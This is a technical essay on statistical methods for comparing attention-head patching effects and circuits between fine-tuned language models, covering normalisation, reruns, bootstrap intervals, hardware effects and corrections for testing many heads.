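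Ranks stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the effects, so they remove the most variation between runs but also lose the most information. The head ranks first in both A and B, for example, although its effect has halved. Further down the list, most effects are close to zero and tiny errors can reorder them. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) checked gradient estimates of heads' effects in one model and found a correlation of 0.983 for the effects but only 0.60 for their ranks, though the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. Comparing short lists of the top heads between training runs is therefore reasonable, but a low correlation between complete rankings may not indicate any important difference.

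### The case against standardised coefficients

Social scientists have long argued about a similar way of rescaling effects. In a regression of $y$ on $x$, the slope $b$ is the change in $y$ for each unit of $x$. The standardised coefficient replaces the units with standard deviations:

$$\beta = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y}$$

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) objects that a standardised coefficient measures the spread of $x$ as well as its relationship with $y$, even though standardising appears to make variables with unrelated units comparable. King's proof starts with three observations, in which $x$ is 2, 4 and 4 and $y$ is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation, with $x = 20$ and $y = 9.5$, which lies exactly on the fitted line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of $x$ rises from about 1.2 to 8.4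 and the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98. A researcher who compared the two standardised coefficients would think the relationship had nearly doubled in strength.

The problem is worst when comparing populations, which correspond here to training runs. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations. The university notes *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* describe two populations that differ only in the variance of the variable at the start of a causal chain. Every standardised coefficient differs between the two, so they seem to have nothing in common.

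A z-score among heads has a related flaw, because it depends on the other heads. If the other heads in B became less active and the standard deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.125, the head's z-score would double from 4 to 8 without any change in the head. Dividing by the gap has the same problem, because the other components help to set the gap.

A raw patching effect depends both on how strongly the later layers respond to a head's output and on how much that output differs between the prompts. When the effect is small, it is roughly the product of the two, a gradient multiplied by the change in output, as in attribution patching. The effect can therefore double from one training run to another when only one of the two factors has changed.

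King accepts some rescaling. He points out that a rise in the price of a basket of food from \$10 to \$11 probably matters more than a rise from \$100 to \$101, which is one reason economists use proportional changes in prices. Dividing an effect by the gap is defensible on the same grounds if one logit matters more in a model with a gap of 2 than in a model with a gap of 8. King advises researchers to justify the choice for each variable instead of standardising by habit.

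### Do equal fractions mean equal reliance?

If the head's effect in B were 0.5 logits instead of 1, the head would account for a quarter of the gap in both models. Concluding from this that the models rely on it equally requires several assumptions.

One assumption behind comparing these fractions is that the effect is proportional to the gap. Suppose that in B it follows $e = 0.25 + 0.125g$ instead. This gives the observed 0.5 at a gap of 2, but only 1.25 at a gap of 8, where the head in A has an effect of 2. The head in A therefore has a larger effect than the head in B would have at the same gap, even though their fractions are equal. Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are additive in logits, but additive effects don't have to be proportional to the gap, and Wu and colleagues' work on single prompts shows that they often aren't.

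Both fractions also have to come from the same prompts. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects of activation interventions, tests each model on 50 prompts where that model failed. This is a fair way to compare four intervention methods within one model, since all four get the same prompts, but a poor way to compare models, because a difference between them may come from the prompts.

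The replacements also have to be comparable. Switching from token replacement to noise at least doubled the peak effects in Zhang and Nanda's experiment on facts, which would be enough to explain the difference between A and B. Even two studies that both report zero ablation of a head may have done different things. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed all its heads. Huang compared this with ablating the heads before the mixing, in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and they shared none of their top five heads.

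Comparing interventions across models may also require removing the same amount from each model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small transformers that had anywhere from zero to several heads of the kind under study. Ablating only those heads would have had no effect on some models and a large effect on others, so the researchers instead made attention uniform in every head of every model. Ablating one head at a time showed the same trend, but the effects tended to be weaker in models with several such heads.

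Finally, the models have to compensate equally for the loss of the head. Suppose the head in A contributes 2 logits directly and nothing compensates for its removal. In B, the head contributes 1.5 logits directly, and later layers restore 1 logit when it is removed. The total effect is then 2 logits in A and 0.5 in B, which is a quarter of the gap in each model. But the direct contribution is a quarter of the gap in A and three quarters in B.

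Even if all these assumptions hold, two models can have equal fractions for one head and still perform the task differently. Xu trained the code-word model from a second seed and found that both models used the same four first-layer heads. The second model also used four heads in layers 6 and 7, and removing either group of four lowered its accuracy by a similar amount. In the first model, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 left accuracy at 94.1% at step 10,000. On prompts unlike those in training, the second model reached 66% accuracy, compared with 33% for the first.

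### Matching on the strength of the behaviour

When two models have unequal gaps, a researcher can save checkpoints throughout both training runs, measure the gap at each one on the same prompts, and compare the checkpoints whose gaps are closest. In the original example, suppose A had a gap of 2 at step 300, the same as the finished model B, and the head's effect was 0.9. The head's effect in B is 1, so the two models use the head to nearly the same extent when the behaviour is equally strong. Most of the difference in the head's effect between the finished models arose later, as A's behaviour grew stronger.

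*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It groups the models by their accuracy on the new task, answering science questions, into those below 50%, from 50% to 65%, and above 65%. The two methods preserved similar amounts of the original circuit in the lowest group, but reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more in the highest. The groups match the models' accuracy only roughly, since two models above 65% can still differ considerably. According to the paper's description of its method, the reinforcement learning model also started from the supervised one, so it had received more training.

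The study also illustrates a limit of judging each model against its own performance. Circuits from the original, supervised and reinforcement learning models achieved 1.02, 1.04 and 1.12 times the performance of their full models. Each circuit therefore reproduces its own model's performance, but these ratios don't reflect differences in circuit size. The supervised model's circuit had only about 265 heads, compared with 297 in the original model's.

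Matching training runs on the number of steps is not a substitute for matching them on behaviour. Chen, Le and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation after 29 steps each, and found that supervised fine-tuning had changed the connections between features more. But supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high, so they describe the result as a comparison of two standard recipes, not of the training objectives alone.

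Matching on behaviour also has drawbacks. At step 300, A is early in its training while B has finished, so they may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the recipe. The result also applies only to a gap of 2, and B may never reach a gap of 8. Matching at several gaps helps, as does using one set of prompts to choose checkpoints and another to measure effects. With only one set, the researcher may pick a checkpoint whose gap happens to be unusual on those prompts.

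### Using only prompts where every model succeeds

Another option is to keep the finished models and drop the prompts on which either model lacks the behaviour. This avoids tiny gaps, but it can create a difference between the models. Suppose that in each model the head adds 2 logits on a random half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, with the two halves chosen independently. The other components always add 3 logits in A and nothing in B. The head's average effect is then about 1 logit in both models. B lacks the behaviour wherever its head adds nothing, so dropping those prompts raises the head's average effect to 2 logits in B but leaves it at about 1 in A.

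| Prompts | Head's average effect in A | Head's average effect in B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Those where both gaps are at least 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every prompt passes the test in A because the other components are enough. In B, a prompt passes only if the head is active, so the selection has kept exactly the prompts where B depends on the head.

A researcher who restricts the prompts should report how many were excluded because of each model, and also give the effects on the full set. It is better to choose prompts using other evidence, such as whether the models succeed on a paraphrase of each one. This reduces the bias but won't remove it if the same head is active on both the prompt and its paraphrase.

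### Regression on the gap

A researcher can also use the whole range of gaps within each model. For run $r$ and prompt $i$, this means fitting

$$e_{ri} = \alpha_r + \beta_r\,g_{ri} + \text{error}$$

and comparing the fitted effects at a gap that both models reach. Suppose both models produce the line $e = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}g$. An average gap of 8 then gives an average effect of 2, and an average gap of 2 gives an average effect of 1, exactly as in the original example. At a gap of 4, the effect is 1.33 in both. A and B follow the same rule, and their fractions differ only because the constant $\tfrac{2}{3}$ is a larger part of a small gap.

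The two averages alone can't establish this, since a line fits any two points. The method needs many prompts, and the two models' gaps must cover overlapping ranges. If all of A's gaps are above 5 and all of B's are below 3, comparing the models at 4 means extending both lines beyond the data.

The slope is also easy to misread, because the head's effect is part of the gap. Suppose the contributions of the head and of the other components vary independently across prompts and add up to the gap. The slope is then

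$$\beta = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{head})}{\text{Var}(\text{head}) + \text{Var}(\text{rest})}$$

If the head's contribution has variance 1 and the rest has variance 3, the slope is 0.25 even though the two are unrelated. A steeper slope in another run might only mean that the head's contribution varies more from prompt to prompt, which is King's problem again. One check is to regress the effect on $g - e$, the part of the behaviour that remains after the ablation. In this example, that slope would be zero.

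### Scaling the intervention to the activations

The methods so far adjust the measurements. A researcher can instead adjust the intervention, so that it disturbs both models by the same relative amount. Let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to the head's output at one position, and $x$ the residual stream there. The scaled change is

$$\delta' = \rho\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}\,\delta$$

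where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\rho$ is the same in both models. Suppose the normal patch changes the head's output by a length of 10 in A, where the stream has a length of 100. In B, it changes the output by 2 in a stream of length 40. The patches are 10% and 5% of the stream. Setting $\rho$ to 0.05 halves the patch in A and leaves B's alone. If A responds linearly, the head's effect is then 1 logit in both models.

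So the later layers respond about equally to changes of the same relative size, and the head's larger effect in A comes from a larger change in its output. Dividing by the absolute size of the change would instead give 0.2 logits per unit in A and 0.5 in B. The relative size is usually more informative because normalisation makes later layers respond to the size of a component's output relative to the rest of the stream.

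Scaled patches should be used as well as ordinary ones, because if training made the head write more strongly, equalising the patch sizes removes a real result of training. Enlarging a patch can also produce activations that the model never has on normal text, so shrinking the larger patch is safer than enlarging the smaller one.

Equalising the sizes of the perturbations rules out only one explanation for a difference in their effects. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) used this control to compare ablations across different domains of text. Its pooled index stayed positive in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models (0.027, 0.040 and 0.040), so unequal perturbations don't explain the pattern. The paper proposes instead that the models had to predict different kinds of token.

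Controls also need to be matched for magnitude. When Chen, Le and colleagues ablated a chosen set of features, a feature in a later layer changed up to several times as much as when they ablated the same number of random features. They call this ratio an upper bound because they didn't match the random features for magnitude.

### When one model lacks the behaviour

Suppose a third fine-tune, C, has a gap of 0.05 logits, and ablating the head has an effect of 0.3 logits. The head's fraction of the gap is 0.3/0.05, or 6, and a reader can learn almost nothing about the head from that number. The researcher should report the effect and the gap in logits and leave the fraction blank. If a ratio is necessary, the researcher should divide the effect by the parent's gap, which gives 0.3/4, or 0.075.

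The gap may be small because no head in C performs the function. It could also be small because helpful heads add 3 logits and harmful ones subtract 3, in which case C has most of the mechanism without the behaviour. Listing the positive and negative effects separately would distinguish these cases. Since C and A share a parent, the researcher can also patch the head's output from A into C. If the behaviour appears, C's later layers can use the signal, but its own head isn't supplying it.

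Accuracy is a bad metric here because it can miss an ablation's effect. Huang found that GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The model was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing an answer. The log probability of the right answer could still change in both cases.

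A continuous metric, by contrast, can register an effect on an ability the model doesn't have. Huang chose five heads in GPT-2 small for their effects on copying. Ablating them one at a time also lowered the log probability of correct sums by an average of about 0.27, compared with about 0.02 for random heads. The model couldn't do the sums even before ablation, so this looks more like general disruption than the loss of an arithmetic mechanism. Researchers therefore need a control task before they treat an effect in a model without the behaviour as a remnant of the mechanism.

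Sometimes it is best to leave such models out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* excludes Pythia-70M from its comparison of algorithms because that model never learns the indirect object task. According to the paper, circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, also generally aren't meaningful. After such exclusions, the conclusions apply only to training runs that produced the behaviour. If one recipe produces it with nine seeds out of ten and another with three, that difference is itself a finding, and readers need it before any comparison of heads.

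### A table for reporting

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping patching results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. The table below swaps the rows and columns and covers two models. It puts the measurements before the ratios so that readers who prefer another scale can calculate it. The entries continue the original example, and any values not given above are invented.

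| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe, seed and checkpoint | Recipe 1, seed 1, step 2,000 | Recipe 2, seed 1, step 2,000 |
| Component and basis for the match | Head 9.9; same parent, similar attention patterns | Head 9.9; same parent, similar attention patterns |
| Prompts used and excluded | 500 used, 0 excluded | The same 500 used, 0 excluded |
| Behaviour metric | Logit difference | Logit difference |
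| Intervention | Noising, all positions, output from the paired prompt | Noising, all positions, output from the paired prompt |
| Clean and corrupted readings | 4 and −4 | 1 and −1 |
| Gap | 8 | 2 |
| Total effect (95% interval across prompts) | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.2) | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.2) |
| Direct effect | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fraction of own gap | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fraction of the parent's gap (4 logits) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
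| Effect at a matched gap of 2 | 0.9 (step 300) | 1.0 (step 2,000) |
| Size of the patch relative to the residual stream | 10% | 5% |
| Effect with the patch scaled to 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank and z-score among 144 heads | 1st; 10 | 1st; 4 |

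## Telling a real difference from noise

In the example of models A and B, ablating head 9.9 causes a drop of 2.0 logits in A and 1.0 in B, and the 95% intervals across prompts don't overlap. The two models therefore differ on prompts of this kind. This doesn't show that the difference comes from the training recipes, because each recipe produced only one model, and a second pair of training runs might have given drops of 1.4 and 1.5. An interval across prompts leaves out at least three other sources of variation.

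| What varies | How a researcher measures it | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Draw new prompts from the same templates, or resample the old ones | The effect holds for this kind of prompt |
| Templates | Put the same task in other words | The effect holds for the task |
| Estimator settings | Repeat the analysis with another approximation, replacement or way of averaging | The effect doesn't come from the method |
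| Training seeds | Train the model again | The effect comes from the recipe |

### Prompts and estimator settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's effect as a random quantity that varies with the prompt. They measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the same effects with EAP, which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

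A spread of this size has little effect on an average over many prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 3.2% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But when a researcher applies a cutoff to the averages to get a list of edges, an edge just above the cutoff in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

To see how much the lists change, Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The mean for the bootstrap samples was 0.561, and two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. New datasets from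 the same generators gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. It is odd that the bootstrap figure is lower than the one for new datasets, since two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The averages may not cover the same conditions, as there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement, for instance.

Estimator settings affected which circuit was found even when the data were held fixed. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of EAP and its variants. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so they were about equally good. One had 28 edges and another had 10, and their reported Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3. A third circuit had 16 edges. Its index with the 28-edge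 circuit was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contained all 16 of its edges. A difference in size lowers the Jaccard index even when one circuit contains the other.

The indirect object results for this model are weaker evidence. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model may well be less stable than ones that do reproduce it.

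Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold is much harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge of seven lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing one edge of 100 lowers it only to 0.98. A researcher who reports each component's effect with an interval, instead of listing which components are in the circuit, doesn't need the cutoff.

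Part of this instability comes from the estimator, and a better one can reduce it. Wu and colleagues found circuits on four samples of 1,000 prompts, using both CEAP and EAP-IG, the method CEAP corrects. The CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did.

### Templates

Changing a prompt's wording can change the circuit itself, and no estimator can remove that variation. Wu and colleagues separately found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template on the indirect object and later-year tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it.

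This seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. One possible explanation is that they averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges. The average over a mixture of prompts can be stable even if few individual prompts use the resulting circuit.

Overlap between the circuits for different templates also needs a baseline, such as the overlap between unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues looked at models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping they would use one circuit for all phrasings. The overlap between templates did rise as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, by a similar amount on one of the tasks. The models may have reused the same few parts for everything.

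For a study of effects, the practical consequence is that prompts from one template aren't independent observations. Suppose a head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2 and within a template with one of 0.3. With 15 templates of 100 prompts each, the standard error of the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{15} + \frac{0.3^2}{1500}} \approx 0.052$$

Treating the 1,500 prompts as independent gives about 0.009. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates first, then prompts within them, avoids this mistake.

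### Certified circuits

Another response to unstable circuits is to keep only the edges that survive changes to the dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each prompt with probability $p$, search for a circuit using the prompts that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the search selects an edge in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the repetitions, the edge goes into the circuit. If the search rejects it that often, the edge stays out. In all other cases the method abstains, and the edge is left out as unstable. With high confidence, decisions to include or exclude an edge then hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions, where

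$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the paper's usual settings for image models, $r$ is 1. This is a weak guarantee, because drawing a fresh sample would replace every prompt. Higher deletion rates give larger values of $r$, up to 59 in the paper's experiments, but need larger datasets. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect object task was as accurate as the best EAP-IG circuit and had 58% fewer edges.

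Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds. They present this as a check on the certification procedure, so the seeds evidently control the random deletions. Every network in the study is pretrained and stays fixed, so an edge certified in GPT-2 small could be missing from a copy retrained from scratch.

### How many runs and how many prompts

Retraining a model with a different seed can change its score by more than the size of the test set would suggest. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, while sampling 1,000 test questions implied an error of only ±3.4 points. Using the standard deviation of 4.4 points,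 they calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference about 40. These run counts are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval would be about 2 to 28 points.

The same reasoning applies to component effects. Suppose a researcher measures a head's effect in $R$ training runs of one recipe, using the same $n$ prompts each time. The variance of the overall mean is

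$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{Rn}$$

The run variance reflects how much the head's effect, averaged over prompts, differs between training runs. The prompt variance reflects how much the effect, averaged over runs, differs between prompts. The interaction is the remaining variation, such as when a prompt gives an unusually large effect in only one run. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses this model for agents trained by reinforcement learning, with maps in place of prompts and a further term for randomness in the evaluation. Patching also has this randomness if the replacement is resampled rather than fixed.

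Adding prompts reduces only the last two terms. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 0.10 between runs, 0.30 between prompts and 0.20 for the interaction, with effects measured as fractions of the gap.

| Training runs | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.039 |

With four runs, the standard error can't fall below $0.10/\sqrt{4} = 0.05$, however many prompts the researcher adds. The usual calculation includes only the spread across prompts, so a researcher with one model and 10,000 prompts will report a standard error of 0.0036, which is about 28 times too small for a claim about the recipe.

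Yes-or-no results make it harder to tell a real difference from noise. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without on a simple grid-world task. About ten pairs of agents would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. It would take about a hundred pairs to detect the same difference in how often agents passed a threshold for having "acquired" the task, because 76% of the variation in that result came from randomness in the evaluation. Whether a head belongs to a circuit is also decided by a threshold, which probably discards information in the same way.

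### Paired prompts and the multi-bootstrap

To compare two training recipes, a researcher should test a model from each on the same prompts and subtract one model's effect from the other's on each prompt. Suppose a head's effects on three prompts are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 logits in one model and 2.6, 0.7 and −0.1 in the other. The effects vary widely within each model, but the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting removes the variation between prompts that both models share. Some variation remains if some prompts favour one recipe more than other prompts do, but its influence on the average difference shrinks as the researcher adds prompts.

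Pairing prompts does not reduce variation between runs. With four runs per recipe and a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the standard error of the difference is at least $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05$, or about 0.07. An observed difference would then have to be about 0.17 or more to be significant in a standard t-test.

Researchers can also pair training runs, for instance by giving both recipes the same initial weights and data order. Pairing helps only if a seed that raises the effect under one recipe tends to raise it under the other. Reveron-Fonseca pairs runs in this way and treats the training seed, not the map, as the unit of analysis. The test flips the sign of each pair's difference, since either sign is equally likely if the recipes are equivalent. Four pairs allow 16 sign patterns, so even four differences in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. At least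 six pairs are needed to get a p-value below 0.05.

The multi-bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for runs and prompts together. Sellam and colleagues introduced it with MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of the language model BERT that share a recipe and differ in seed. For component effects it works as follows:

1. The researcher arranges the effects in a grid, with a row for each training run and a column for each prompt.
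2. The researcher draws $R$ rows with replacement and, separately, $n$ columns with replacement, then averages the effects where they cross. Every selected run keeps the same selected prompts.
3. The researcher repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

To compare two recipes, the researcher uses the same draw of prompts for both and records the difference between their averages. Runs are drawn separately for each recipe unless they are paired. The method can't compensate for having few runs. With four runs, it underestimates the run term of the variance by a quarter on average, which makes its intervals too narrow.

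### Reruns as a yardstick

A researcher can test whether fine-tuning changed a model more than repeating the fine-tuning would change the result, rather than whether an average differs from zero. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen and colleagues ran this test on a graph of sparse features in Qwen3-1.7B. Each edge joins a feature in layer 14 to one in layer 22, and its weight is the average product of their activations over 500 passages of general text. Chen and colleagues kept the 10,000 strongest edges and defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their graphs.

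Each recipe was trained several times, and the distances between its runs form its rerun band. A run counts as outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two runs of that recipe are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
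| Preference tuning, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference tuning, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference tuning, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Light reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, but two reruns differed from each other by about 185, so variation between runs could account for more than half of the apparent effect of training. The supervised runs still fell clearly outside the range expected from noise, as did four runs on Llama-3.1-8B.

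Preference-tuned runs sit near the edge of their band, so whether they fall outside it can depend on how the distance between models is measured. Chen and colleagues tried five measures on runs with 29 steps of preference tuning, and the number outside the band ranged from none to three of four. With supervised fine-tuning, every run was outside the band by every measure.

These distances compare patterns of activity, not the effects of heads, but the procedure doesn't depend on the statistic. A researcher could list each model's 144 head effects, define the distance between two models as the average difference between their lists, and build the band from these distances.

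### Subtracting the base model's value

A measurement on a fine-tuned model may reflect something already present in the base model. In Chen and colleagues' graph for the model trained by reinforcement learning, the most connected 1% of active features in layer 22 received 42.9% of the incoming weight, compared with 42.7% in the base model's graph. Randomly reassigning the weights in the base model's graph gives about 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the trained model might therefore report a concentration about 20 standard deviations above chance and credit it to reinforcement learning.

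Comparing a result with chance can show that it isn't random, but not that training caused it. For example, if ablating a head causes a drop of 2.0 logits after fine-tuning but already caused a drop of 1.9 in the parent model, training accounts for at most 0.1. The researcher should compare that 0.1 with the reruns.

### The hardware effect

Chen and colleagues found that the type of graphics card could also change their results. They had built the base model's graph on one type and many of the fine-tuned models' graphs on others. When they rebuilt the base graph on newer cards with the same weights, code and text, the new graph was 0.037 away from the original, about as far as two training runs are from each other. Rebuilding a graph on its original type of card reproduced it exactly. They suspect that low-precision arithmetic runs slightly differently on different hardware, which reorders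 the edges near the cutoff.

The error had produced a plausible finding. In the original analysis, no preference-tuned runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and four did at 60, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the effect depended on the amount of training. With every graph built on one type of card, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. Patching studies should likewise measure the parent and all its descendants on the same hardware, especially when the result is a list of top components.

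Fixing the seed doesn't remove this kind of variation from training either. When Chen and colleagues trained a preference-tuned model again with the same seed, code and type of graphics card, the new run matched the old one for a few steps and then diverged.

### Displacement without a changed mechanism

Supervised fine-tuning reliably changed which features were active together. To find out whether it had changed how the model computes its answers, Chen and colleagues preregistered a causal test and ran it on 4,816 new prompts. They corrupted the layer-14 features that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph. With graphs of 10,000 edges, this moved the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting random features that were active equally often. The median ratio was 3.5, so a minority of prompts account for much of the average.

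These features matter, but they may have mattered just as much before fine-tuning. If training had built a new mechanism from them, they should have become more important in the fine-tuned model than in the base, relative to features that appeared only in the base model's graph. The result was the opposite with graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. With 2,000 edges, the features specific to the base model failed a preliminary faithfulness check, so that comparison couldn't be interpreted. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that fine-tuning changed the pattern of activity rather than the mechanism.

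### What a few reruns can establish

The average distance between the supervised runs and the base model is many times the standard deviation of the distances between reruns. For the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, it is 17.8 standard deviations from the mean of those distances. This figure can't be converted to a p-value like an ordinary z-score, because the six distances between reruns are not independent. They come from only four training runs, and each run contributes to three of them.

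Chen and colleagues derive how strong the evidence can be. If fine-tuning changes the model no more than a rerun does, the base model is just like another run. The $k + 1$ models are then exchangeable, meaning that we could relabel them without changing any probabilities. We define an outlier as a model that is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other.

There can be at most one outlier. If A is the outlier, A is farther from a third model C than B is. If B is the outlier, B is farther from C than A is. Both can't be true. Each of the $k + 1$ models is equally likely to be the outlier, so the probability that it is the base model is at most

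$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, all outside the band, this gives 0.20, however large the distances are. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 supervised runs, all outside the band, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048. If the researcher looks at only one run's distance from the base, the limit is weaker, at $1/k$.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, the four supervised runs were 0.057 to 0.062 from the base and the four preference-tuned runs were 0.032 to 0.036 from it, so the two ranges are disjoint. If the recipes were equivalent, any four of the eight runs would be equally likely to carry the label "supervised". There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, and only two of them give disjoint ranges, with the supervised runs either all above or all below. Hence

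$$p \le \frac{2}{70} \approx 0.029$$

The same calculation works for a head's effect in four models trained with each recipe. The limit of $1/(k+1)$ is harder to interpret, because all the runs started from the base model, so it isn't really like another run. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call exchangeability a modelling choice, and they rest their claim about supervised fine-tuning on the size of the change, its replication in Llama and the comparison with preference tuning.

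### Testing 144 heads

A p-value of 0.029 is reasonable evidence for one head chosen in advance. But if a researcher compares all 144 heads of GPT-2 small between two equivalent recipes, with four runs of each, about four heads will have non-overlapping ranges by chance. The usual threshold of 0.05 would produce up to seven false discoveries on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With four runs per recipe, the lowest p-value a rank test can give is 0.029, so no head can pass either correction. With eight runs per recipe, the p-value could be as low as 2/12,870, or about 0.00016, which is low enough to pass both.

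With only a few runs, it is better to test the largest difference. The researcher calculates a standardised difference between the recipes for each head and records the largest, then repeats this for all 70 ways of assigning the recipe labels to the models. Each model's 144 effects stay together, which preserves the correlations between heads. If the true labels give the largest value, and only swapping the two recipes' labels equals it, the head with the largest difference has a p-value of 0.029 after correction for all 144 tests. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a few heads using one set of training runs and test only those in another.

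A difference found in a single training run may not hold in others, even after correcting for the number of components tested. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nasermoghadasi in which 146 sparse features remained significant after Holm's correction. The strongest of them was the top feature in only one of five runs with different seeds.

### Results inside the band

All five reinforcement learning runs were inside their band, but Chen and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning left the model's internals unchanged. A sixth run, left out of the band because its checkpoint no longer existed, had clearly learned function calling, the task it was trained on, with accuracy about 36 points above the base model's. The graphs came from general text, so they could easily have missed changes specific to that task.

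The band can also hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose every run makes the same 100 edge replacements in the base model's graph, plus another 100 that differ from run to run. Each run then differs from the base by 200 edges. Any two runs also differ by 200 edges, because each has 100 new edges that the other lacks and keeps 100 old edges that the other dropped. The distance from the base equals the distance between reruns, although half of each run's change is the same in every run.

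The reinforcement learning runs had different numbers of steps, and one used a different reward, so the band is probably wider than it would be if only the seeds had differed. A result outside a wider band is more convincing evidence of a real difference, but a result inside it does less to rule one out.

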